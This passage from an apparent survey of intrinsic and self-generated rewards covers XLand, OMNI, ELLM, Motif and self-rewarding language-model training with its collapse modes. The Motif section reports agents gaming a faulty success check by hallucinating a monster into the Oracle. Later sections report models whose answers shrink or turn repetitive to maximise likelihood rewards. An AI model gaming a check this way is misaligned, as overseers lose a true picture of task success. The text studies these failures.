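Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from. The training software therefore tries each task ten times with the agent and ten times with a policy that acts randomly. With thresholds that the paper gives as examples, it would keep a task only if

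- the agent beats the random policy by more than 2 points in all ten attempts, so the task isn't too hard;
- the agent never scores more than 450, so it still has something to learn;
- the random policy averages less than 5, so the task requires some skill.

The thresholds change during training. The software trains several agents with different thresholds and from time to time replaces a weaker agent with a slightly altered copy of a stronger one. In one comparison, removing the task filter lowered the 10th-percentile score across test tasks by about 65 per cent.

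The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could do, without having practised any of them. This is a weak test, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough to pass. In a separate, more informative test on hand-written tasks, the agent earned 39 per cent of the 900 points before any practice and 77 per cent after 100 million steps, which took about half an hour. An agent trained from scratch for the same number of steps earned 9 per cent, and nothing on most of the tasks.

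The agent's failures show how much depends on the generator. No training world contained a pit without a way out, and when Stooke and colleagues put the agent in front of one, it fell in and stayed there. It did better in another world the generator could not produce, where the target was on a high platform with no ramp. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the platform, then froze the slab in place and climbed up. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may just move things around when it has no better plan.

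### Learning a new task in a few attempts

DeepMind's next agent could also improve at a new task without changing its network's weights. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes this Adaptive Agent, or AdA, and a version of XLand with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. This version adds rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might be replaced by a purple cube when they come close together. Some of the rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment.

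AdA gets several attempts at each task, and its memory carries over from one attempt to the next. If it combines the wrong objects in the first attempt and reaches a dead end, it can try another pair in the second. RL², which transferred a policy with memory in the tests of learned rewards, works the same way on a much smaller scale.

On 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, more attempts improved AdA's score in over 80 per cent of cases. On 30 hand-written tasks, its median score rose with practice about as quickly as that of human players, although the players reported a lag in the controls that may have lowered their scores. AdA failed a few tasks that the human players could solve. One of these required using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand.

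AdA did better when it trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks than on a pool of 200 million, and much better when the software selected tasks than when it drew them uniformly. The best selection method kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA seemed to fall furthest short of what it could achieve.

### A rival to intrinsic pretraining

This approach is the main alternative to intrinsic pretraining because it too spares designers from writing a reward for every task. Throughout training, the agent also practices achieving goals it has not seen before, as it will have to do later.

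In return, designers need a simulator that can check every goal, and they have to anticipate which kinds of goal are worth having. The goal generator is effectively a hand-built reward prior. XLand has no goals such as being gentle or drawing a picture, because its rules can't express them.

DeepMind's tests covered many more tasks than most tests of intrinsic pretraining, but they don't prove that training on tasks prepares agents better. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, 20,000 times as long as Keller and colleagues' agents explored Craftax, and neither DeepMind study trained an agent on an intrinsic reward alone for a comparable time.

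The two approaches can also work together. The first two generations of XLand agents trained on a reward of

r = |goal satisfied now − goal satisfied one step ago|

which is 1 whenever the goal becomes true or stops being true. An agent can earn it repeatedly by achieving the goal, undoing it and achieving it again. This encourages the agent to move things around, so it works much like an exploration bonus, though it isn't intrinsic because it refers to the assigned goal. By the end of this phase, agents earned some reward on 91 per cent of test tasks but were not yet good at many of them. Later generations switched to the ordinary task reward. In a test of early training, agents without this reward or the task filter learned nothing useful.

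### Choosing which goals to practise

An agent that draws its own goals from memory still has to choose which ones to practise. Bendib and colleagues point out that drawing goals uniformly wastes practice on trivial, unreachable and redundant ones. They describe several alternatives, such as favouring goals at the edge of what the agent has explored or in places it has seldom visited.

Two other rules use the agent's record of success to choose goals. A competence rule picks goals that the agent reaches only some of the time, and a learning-progress rule picks goals for which the agent's success rate is changing. Learning progress appeared earlier as a reward for better predictions, but here it determines which goals the agent practises, and the reward for reaching a goal stays the same.

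Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, measure progress by comparing a recent average of the success rate with a slower one:

progress = |recent average − slower average|

The table shows how the two rules would treat five made-up goals, if the competence rule accepts any success rate between 0.2 and 0.8.

| Goal | Recent average | Slower average | Competence rule | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
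| Already mastered | 0.98 | 0.98 | Skip | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | Skip | 0 |
| Improving | 0.40 | 0.25 | Practise | 0.15 |
| Getting worse | 0.60 | 0.85 | Practise | 0.25 |
| Decided by a coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | Practise | 0 |

An agent following the competence rule would practise the coin toss forever, much as a curious agent watches a noisy television. An agent following the learning-progress rule ignores the coin toss, except when the averages differ by chance. Because the formula takes the absolute difference, this agent also returns to goals it is forgetting.

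Zhang and colleagues give more weight to changes at low success rates, so a rise from 1 to 5 per cent counts for more than a rise from 91 to 95 per cent. They also compare each success rate with that of random actions, because an agent may succeed at an easy task by luck before it has learned anything.

### Learnable but dull

Learning progress doesn't distinguish useful goals from pointless ones. An agent could make steady progress for years on slightly different ways to arrange silverware. *OMNI* therefore uses a language model to filter out dull tasks.

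The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the game's 22 achievements as a hierarchy up to eight levels deep, from collecting wood to mining a diamond. Zhang and colleagues removed the survival part of the game and kept 15 achievements as the "interesting" tasks. They added 90 "boring" tasks, such as collecting 7 pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed.

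The software gave GPT-3, an early language model, a description of the game and a list of tasks that the agent could already do, then asked which of the others were interesting. If GPT-3 called a task boring, the software made the agent 1,000 times less likely to practise it. The reward was still 1 for completing the chosen task. After 100 million steps, the agents had learned the following numbers of tasks, counting a task as learned at a success rate of 20 per cent:

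| How the software chose tasks | All tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| By learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 | 78% |

The advantage of learning progress over uniform choice depends heavily on the impossible tasks, which make up 91 per cent of the total. An agent that chooses uniformly wastes at least that share of its practice. The language model's contribution is easier to interpret, because learning progress already screens out impossible tasks.

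The filtered agent also learned more of the boring tasks, about 68 compared with 46, although it rarely practised them. Presumably it learned some of them while practising other tasks, since learning to make a stone pickaxe involves collecting plenty of wood.

Zhang and colleagues decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and GPT-3's filter worked almost as well as one that used their list. The test of GPT-3's judgement was fairly easy, because most of the boring tasks differed from an interesting one only by a number. The filter also helped when the boring tasks were combinations or rewordings of interesting ones. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, the agent learned 8 tasks with the filter and 4 without it, but its average success rate was below 1 per cent either way.

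In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 both invented the tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. This agent learned more tasks than agents trained on random ones. However, a random task could require meeting up to ten conditions in a row, while GPT-4 suggested tasks like picking up a knife, so the number of tasks learned partly reflects how easy they were.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) uses a language model to write the code for whole environments. Its archive of earlier tasks is too long for one prompt, so the prompt includes only a few related tasks, and the model proposes a new one. The software then finds the most similar tasks in the archive and prompts a model to judge whether the new task is interesting by comparison.

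### Goals from a description of the scene

The method that Du and colleagues propose, Exploring with LLMs (ELLM), uses a language model's suggestions as the source of reward. It repeats four steps:

1. A program describes what the agent can see and what it is carrying.
2. A language model receives this description and a list of possible verbs, and suggests goals, such as chopping down a tree.
3. The agent acts, and a program describes what happened.
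4. A second language model turns the goals and the description of what happened into lists of numbers. If the description is similar enough to one of the goals, the agent earns a reward equal to the similarity.

Each goal pays only once per episode. Without this limit, the agent could chop down trees forever.

Du and colleagues tested ELLM in a version of Crafter with extra actions, many of them useless, such as eating a zombie. Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on code, suggested the goals. Without any task reward, the agent learned to unlock about 6 achievements per episode. Agents rewarded for novelty, including RND and APT, averaged fewer than 3. An agent rewarded only for sensible goals from a hand-written list reached 9.

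About 65 per cent of Codex's suggestions were sensible and achievable, while 16 per cent defied common sense. But 32 per cent of the goals for which the agent earned a reward defied common sense. The agent therefore earned a good part of its reward by following foolish suggestions, since the formula gives the same reward for a foolish goal as for a sensible one.

A missing suggestion can do more lasting harm. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the player needs to mine stone, so the agent had no direct reason to learn to make one. Du and colleagues propose adding a novelty reward such as RND to fill such gaps.

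When the agents later trained on specific tasks, continuing from the pretrained policy worked badly for every pretraining method. Training a new agent and taking half of its exploratory actions from the pretrained policy worked better. With that approach, ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks. Its best version also received the list of steps each task required, which gave it an advantage over the novelty methods.

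ELLM also helped in Housekeep, a simulated home where a robot has to put misplaced objects where people think they belong. During pretraining, ELLM did better than the novelty methods in three of four rooms. Du and colleagues chose this test because it depends heavily on common sense. They expect less benefit when a goal is hard to put into words, as with fine hand movements.

### Training a reward from a language model's preferences

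ELLM has to query a language model while the agent plays. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) queries one beforehand and trains a small network to reproduce its preferences. The paper tests this in NetHack, a difficult dungeon game that shows a short text message, such as "The door opens", on 10 to 20 per cent of screens.

They collected messages from earlier games and asked Llama 2, a language model from Meta, which message in each of 500,000 pairs was the better sign of progress. A reward network then learned to give each message a number r, so that the probability of preferring message 1 to message 2 is

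P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

For example, if r₁ is 2 and r₂ is 0, P is 0.88. During play, the agent gets no reward for messages in the lower half of the ranking. For any other message, it gets r/N³ the Nth time the message appears in an episode, so a message with an r of 1 gives a reward of 1 the first time, 0.125 the second time and 0.037 the third.

Agents trained on Motif's reward alone got a higher NetHack score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. When the task was to reach the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained on the task reward never succeeded, with or without RND, while Motif's agents made substantial progress.

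Klissarov and colleagues think Motif works partly because it rewards events that tend to lead to further progress. An agent that earns a reward for opening a door doesn't need to discover that doors lead to new rooms. The reward also made agents more cautious. Agents trained on the score hurried down to levels where stronger monsters killed them, while Motif's agents fought more and lived longer. Killing the pet that players start with raises the score, and agents trained on the score did this in 99 per cent of games, compared with 33 per cent for Motif's agents.

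Motif's prompt makes it less surprising that Motif beat the score. The prompt included an instruction for Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximise the score, and listed killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs as ways to do it. Without that instruction, Motif still performed well, but significantly worse. The recorded messages also came from agents trained on the score.

### Hallucinating the goal

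In the hardest task, the agent earns a reward for standing next to the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. Motif's agents trained on both rewards succeeded in about 30 per cent of games. No earlier agent had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

But Motif's agents almost never left the first level. They waited, sometimes for thousands of turns, until they met a yellow mould, then killed it and ate it, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. The agents then stayed close to a monster without attacking until it happened to look like the Oracle, and the program that checks for success counted this as success.

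The flaw was in the task's success check, not in Llama 2's preferences. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the trick, and neither did the algorithms others had tried in this environment, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Klissarov and colleagues explain that the agents learned from Motif's reward to survive long enough to exploit the flaw. They call this "misalignment by composition", because each reward led to acceptable behaviour on its own but the combination did not. When they changed the check so that hallucinating didn't count, Motif's agents still found the real Oracle, though less often.

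Rewording the prompt while keeping nearly the same meaning was enough for the agents to learn to go down and find the Oracle. The same rewording had no significant effect on the ordinary score task. A designer therefore can't tell from reading a prompt whether the resulting reward will lead to the intended behaviour.

Another failure did come from Llama 2's preferences. It favoured messages about armour and weapons, which would make sense for a human player, but the agents had no action for using these objects. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the division by N³, the agents got stuck in endless loops, trying to do things they could not do. Llama 2 also tended to favour longer messages, regardless of their content.

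### Newer language models and newer methods

The language models in these experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. Motif's agents did better with larger versions of Llama 2, and Du and colleagues found that larger models suggested better goals. Current models may not make some of the errors, such as the missing pickaxe. Using a stronger model as the judge would not have fixed the faulty success check, however, and might have helped the agents exploit it sooner.

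Later work has changed when and how researchers consult the model. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) collects a language model's judgements of NetHack messages while the agent trains, instead of using old recordings. The model labels each message as helpful or not. The prompt again states that the agent should maximise the score.

*Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025) trains language models to play a text version of Crafter. It counts how many of the 22 tasks an agent can do when instructed, and measures how far the agent gets in a long game without instructions. The second measure matters because an agent that can make a pickaxe on request might never make one on its own when it needs stone.

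*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) asks a language model to consider the learner as well as the tasks. In Craftax, a larger game based on Crafter, one policy learns many goals and earns a reward only when it reaches the current one. The prompt includes this information and an instruction not to assume that the policy can reason in language or already knows how the game works. An interesting goal may be poor practice if the learner has no chance of reaching it yet.

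Researchers have also applied these ideas to language models that set problems for themselves.

### Is a language model's reward still intrinsic?

Klissarov and colleagues and Du and colleagues both describe their methods as intrinsic motivation, which is defensible. ELLM's reward formula doesn't include the task the agent will face later. The agent earns rewards for reaching many different goals, as in other methods that reward competence, but only once per goal in each episode. The language model only narrows the choice to goals that people might care about.

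The argument against calling these rewards intrinsic is that they depend on what events mean, which rules them out under Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition. Llama 2 ranks an opening door above a solid wall because of what doors are for. Meta had also trained this version of Llama 2 on human preferences, so those preferences indirectly shape Motif's network, making it somewhat like an ordinary, extrinsic reward model.

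Under the working definition of intrinsic reward, Motif with its usual prompt is extrinsic, because the prompt mentions the game's score. Without that mention, Motif is harder to classify. Llama 2 must still state the goal of NetHack before it compares messages, so the task comes from what the model learned in training. The division by N³ is the only part of Motif's reward that depends purely on the agent's own history. ELLM is closer to intrinsic, because its language model is prompted only for what to do next, though the prompt also includes examples of good answers.

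Motif's results show that a language model can easily provide knowledge of what people want when people have written enough about the subject, not that an agent can prepare for tasks without this knowledge. Llama 2 could describe NetHack in detail, but another language model that Klissarov and colleagues tried, FLAN-T5, called it a first-person shooter.

A useful test would be a game nobody has written about, in which keys don't open doors and the best food looks like poison. A visit count would work as well there as in any other game, but a language model's suggestions might be worse than none until it had data on how the game worked.

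## Can a language model train on rewards it computes itself?

Motif used a language model's preferences to train a separate game-playing agent. A language model can also be the agent that learns. In that case, the state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the probability the model gives each possible next token.

Developers usually train a language model first to predict the next token in a huge collection of human writing. They then use reinforcement learning to make answers that earn higher rewards more likely. In one method, the rewards are the scores of a reward model, which predicts people's preferences. Another method uses verifiable rewards. A program gives 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem matches a known answer, or if a piece of code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

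Human ratings and verifiable rewards are both extrinsic, and both require human work for each new subject. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, point out that human ratings are expensive and may be biased, while verifiable rewards need answer keys or test suites. They also expect people to struggle to judge the work of models more capable than humans. Several groups have therefore trained models on questions without the answers, using rewards the models compute themselves.

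### Confidence and agreement

Zhao, Kang and colleagues' method, Intuitor, rewards a model for confidence. At each token, it measures how far the model's probabilities, p, depart from U, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The reward is the average over the T tokens of an answer:

self-certainty = (1/T) Σₜ D(U ‖ pₜ)

With a vocabulary of four tokens and natural logarithms, equal probabilities give 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08.

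The training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many groups use for language models. The model writes several answers to each question, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers to a question get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

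Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tests:

| Training reward | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval (predicting code's output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Matching the known answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
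| Matching the model's most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Models trained on self-certainty came within 3.4 points of those trained on known answers in mathematics and did better on code, which was not part of the training. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, improved from 0.2 to 71.1 per cent on GSM8K. It had produced repetitive text before training, so much of the gain probably came from learning to give a readable answer. Other groups use entropy minimisation, which rewards a model for low entropy in its next-token probabilities.

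The third row of the table uses a reward from *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The model answers a question 64 times, a program finds the most common final answer, and each attempt that gave this answer earns a reward of 1. This reward is also intrinsic, because the program compares the model's answers only with one another. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on the same questions it will be tested on, but without their answers.

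TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1 to 54.9, but its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1 to 27.7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gained less, with its average rising from 26.8 to 35.0.

### Why the favourite answer grows

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all these rewards lead to sharpening, which means that the model becomes more certain of the answers it already favoured. For the majority reward, the derivation has four steps:

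1. Training often includes a penalty for departing from a reference model, π_ref. The aim is then to maximise E[r(y)] − β × D(π ‖ π_ref), where r(y) is the reward for answer y and β is the strength of the penalty.
2. Define a new policy π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity in step 1 equals β log Z − β × D(π ‖ π\*). Since Z doesn't depend on π and a divergence is never below 0, the best policy is π\*.
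3. The reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest. So π\* multiplies the probability of the majority answer by e^(1/β), leaves the others alone, and rescales them all.
4. If the majority answer had a share p of the probability, its new odds are e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p).

If β is 1, an answer with a 60 per cent share has odds of 1.5. One full update multiplies the odds by 2.72, to 4.08, which raises the share to about 80 per cent. A second raises it to 92 per cent and a third to 97. The formula doesn't include whether the answer is correct, so a wrong answer's share grows just as fast as a right one's.

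Sharpening can still improve a model's average score. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60 per cent on six problems out of ten. On the other four, it gives the right answer 30 per cent and a single wrong answer more. If it samples its answers from these probabilities, its average score is 48 per cent. After complete sharpening it always gives the most probable answer, so it gets the first six problems right and scores 60 per cent.

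### What the convergence theorem assumes

He et al. prove that repeated updates drive the most common answer's share to 100 per cent. Each round, the remaining gap is multiplied by e^(−1/β), which is 0.37 when β is 1. The proof assumes that the most common answer never changes and that every update increases its share.

The second assumption is too weak as stated, because a share could rise from 60 to 65 to 67.5 per cent and so on without ever passing 70. The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger condition, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction η of the distance to the full update. This is enough for the share to reach 100 per cent.

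It doesn't justify the stated rate, though, because that rate requires full updates and real training makes partial ones. Near the limit, a partial update shrinks the gap by a factor of

1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β))

With β at 1 and η at 0.1, this factor is 0.94, so cutting the gap to a tenth takes about 35 rounds instead of two or three. Further from the limit, the gap shrinks by a smaller proportion each round. A full update from 60 per cent reduces the gap from 40 points to about 20, a factor of 0.49.

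The derivation also makes the current model the new reference at every round. If the reference instead stays fixed at the initial model, as in Intuitor's objective, the best share for the majority reward is the one from step 4. With β at 1, training would then stop at 80 per cent. In practice, β is usually so small that this limit hardly matters. At 0.005, the value Intuitor used, the odds grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰. The default runs by He and colleagues had no penalty, so the theorem's rate doesn't apply to them.

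The general conclusion that the most common answer takes over agrees with a direct test. In training on four problems separately, the same answer stayed the most common throughout each run. It started with 7 to 15 per cent of the votes and had at least 98.5 per cent after 50 steps. But the researchers drew 1,024 answers per step for this test, compared with 8 in ordinary training. When the most common answer makes up only a tenth of the model's answers, another answer will often come first in a sample of 8.

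The paper includes a proof sketch for rewards based on low entropy or high probability. Self-certainty needs a separate argument because a more probable answer doesn't always have higher self-certainty.

If the theorem's assumptions held on every problem, the model's final accuracy would equal that of its initial majority vote, which may be higher or lower than the model's initial accuracy. But Zuo and colleagues report final scores above the initial majority vote, so training changed some majority answers from wrong to right. That can't happen if the model's answers to each problem separately converge on the initial majority answer.

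### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with known answers and once with the majority reward. Early in training, the model trained with the majority reward scored at least as well on three competition tests as the one trained with known answers. After that, its answers agreed with one another more and more while its accuracy fell.

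They then varied the randomness of the answers, the batch size, the penalty and the number of votes, using five rewards. The model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. With the most stable settings, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. A penalty of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps, as one might expect from a factor of e²⁰⁰.

Training collapsed sooner when the majority vote used more answers. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers per question and within 220 with 16, but lasted for a full pass with 8 or fewer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in the votes. One is chance variation in a small sample, which more votes reduce. The other arises when the model's most likely answer is wrong. More votes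 then only make the wrong label more consistent, and in general nobody can detect the error without outside information.

The five rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What earns the most | How training fails |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreeing with the other answers | Accuracy declines gradually |
| Self-certainty | Token probabilities far from equal | Accuracy declines gradually |
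| Probability of the whole answer | A high product of token probabilities | Answers become too short |
| Average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Likely tokens throughout | Text becomes repetitive |
| Low token entropy | One dominant choice at every token | Text becomes repetitive |

The third failure occurs because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which favors short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage, but a model can then raise its average by repeating a phrase, since each repetition is easy to predict.

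Self-certainty and majority voting held up best, and neither collapsed during the first pass. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) also examines whether the gains from average self-certainty can last. It replaces the average with votes that compare answers at several levels of certainty.

To see whether training corrects errors, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it had preferred at the start. The result depended on whether the most confident of the model's eight sampled answers was usually right, which can happen even when the preferred answer is wrong.

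### Why a small set of problems is safer

Whether the model collapsed depended on the number of training problems. He et al. trained it for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. It collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds and got the same pattern.

They suggest that training on a small set leads the model to memorise answers to particular problems without changing how it reasons elsewhere. In support, they found that the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on 32. Another reason is the way GRPO calculates advantages. With 32 problems in each batch, every problem in the 32-problem set comes up 600 times, compared with once or twice for a problem in the largest set. The model's answers to each problem in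 the small set soon become unanimous, which makes all the advantages 0, so training has almost no further effect.

This favours TTRL's original use, since most tests are short. When the model trained on a 40-problem competition test, it improved on that test and another without collapsing.

Training on a small set of problems was safe even when the votes were wrong. He et al. chose 32 problems on which a wrong answer had won more than 40 per cent of 64 votes. After 100 steps of training, none of the majority answers was right, but scores on two other tests had improved.

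They attribute this to the model becoming more decisive in general, which helps when the answer it is most confident in is right and hurts when that answer is wrong. In a smaller experiment, training on any one of six problems with mostly wrong rewards led the model to solve two other problems it had been getting wrong. But these were the same two it had come to solve when trained on them directly. Its most confident answers to them were already mostly right, so they were favourable choices for the test.

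### How problems interfere with one another

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, traces collapse to the influence that problems have on one another through shared parameters. In Ding's simplified model, each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Only problem i affects uᵢ, while all the problems affect v. In a language model, v might represent a habit of giving short answers or a preference for a particular number, and λ is the strength of v's influence.

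If the model votes with three answers, training pushes the log-odds by F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) on average, where p is the probability of +. This push is always towards the majority. The log-odds then change at the rate

(η/N) × F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × (average of F over all problems)

where η is the size of the training step. The first term is sharpening. It is divided by N because each problem gets only a share of the training. The second term comes from v, and it doesn't shrink as N grows because every problem contributes to v.

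When half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, the second term is 0. A chance imbalance makes v drift, which tilts every problem the same way. While the majority on most problems is below 79 per cent, the tilt increases the imbalance that caused it. Once the majorities are larger, the tilt fades. With more problems, the majority on each takes longer to pass 79 per cent, so the tilt has more time to grow. If it grows enough to reverse the problems leaning the other way, every problem ends up with the same answer.

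The number of problems at which this happens is roughly

N = 2.6 / (λ² × log(F_max / F_start))

where F_max is the largest possible push, F_start is the push at the beginning, and 2.6 comes from simulations. With λ at 0.1 and an initial majority of 62 per cent, the formula gives about 500 problems, and the simulated threshold was 536. In simulations well above the threshold, accuracy fell from 80 to 50 per cent while the reward rose almost to 1.

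In this model, problems that begin with a majority above 79 per cent never collapse, however many there are. Ding then tested a small neural network that had to decide whether three digits had a larger sum than three others. A version designed to have no shared direction never collapsed until Ding added one. In an ordinary network, collapse became more common with more problems and with lower initial confidence. But the ordinary network that started out confident, which should be safe according to the formula, still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

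Ding also added a reward for keeping the two answers balanced across problems. The network stopped giving the same answer to every problem, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed a pattern unrelated to the task.

Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the explanation remains a hypothesis for the systems people use. It fits the threshold between 128 and 512 problems in the Qwen experiments, and He and colleagues' comparison of Qwen2.5-1.5B with a version already trained on worked solutions. The original model's rewards were almost all wrong by step 200, while the further-trained version's stayed more than 80 per cent accurate.

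He and colleagues propose choosing models for ordinary reinforcement learning by how long they take to collapse. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from training on known answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. They define collapse as the point where fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards agree with the true ones. Measuring that requires an answer key, although they describe the test as needing no known answers.

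### When random rewards work too

A model can improve when trained on rewards that carry no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with rewards for correct answers. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

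Researchers disagree about the cause, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes three competing explanations. The first, from Shao and colleagues, is that GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching it, but a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches it at 0.024. The effects of random rewards would otherwise cancel out on average, but the limit restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so training strengthens the model's existing habits. This model often reasons by writing code that it doesn't run, which happens to help with mathematics. It did so in 65 per cent of answers before training and in more than 90 per cent afterwards.

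The second explanation is that the model had already seen the test. When given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8 per cent. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found no meaningful gain from random rewards on freshly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards gave stable improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against contamination, noting that its training problems don't appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. This evidence is weaker than the completion test because it concerns the training problems rather than MATH-500, and a list of sources may miss copies elsewhere.

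The third explanation is that strong models benefit whatever their family, and that the bias from GRPO's limit is too small to matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the view that the effect isn't confined to Qwen. The models in that study trained on random rewards, with meaningless strings of tokens in place of problems. The outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, including for OLMo 2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Apparently the instruction brings out behaviour that a model already has, and some random updates make it more common.

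These results weaken the evidence for confidence and majority rewards. For instance, the gain from training on wrong votes may have little to do with the votes. To show that an intrinsic reward caused a gain, researchers would need to train the same model on the same problems with random rewards and find a smaller gain. The test problems should also be newer than the model, and the comparison should include several model families. TTRL's gains with Llama and other models strengthen the evidence for its reward, though it was tested on older public problems.

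Researchers also need to test the untrained model fairly. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen base models scored much lower when prompts followed the official chat format, so training that only adapts a model to the format can look like better reasoning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores that several papers reported for models before training with official or standardised results for the same models, and found discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original given a few worked examples in its prompt, which are easy to add.

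### Models that set their own problems

Confidence and majority rewards still depend on people for the questions. Some methods remove this dependence too, much as agents in earlier sections chose their own goals. Their rewards differ in who judges the answers:

| | The model's own confidence or agreement | An outside check |
|---|---|---|
| People set the problems | Intuitor, TTRL | Ordinary verifiable rewards |
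| The model sets the problems | R-Zero | Absolute Zero |

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one language model, a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger writes problems and receives the highest reward when the Solver's answers split about evenly. The Solver trains on its own majority answers. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's scores by 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.81 points in general reasoning after three rounds.

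The Challenger's reward works against the Solver's because it favours questions that split the Solver's answers evenly, and a majority vote is least reliable on those questions. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's majority answers fell from 79 to 63 per cent. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but gives the Challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human problems into the Solver's training. Performance doesn't always decline quickly, however. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains vision-language models on problems they set themselves. One model's average score in visual mathematics rose from 50.7 to 54.1 per cent after three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising after five.

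Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use the programming language Python as the judge. One model both sets and solves problems about programs. Suppose it writes a program that doubles a number and adds 3, along with the input 5. Python runs the program and returns 13. The solver may then have to

- predict the output from the program and the input;
- find an input that gives 13;
- write the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

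The solver earns a reward when Python confirms its answer. For setting a problem that the solver gets right a share s of the time, the model earns

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The formula gives the highest rewards for problems that the solver almost never gets right, although Zhao, Wu and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The reward is 0.875 for one success in eight attempts and 0.5 for four in eight.

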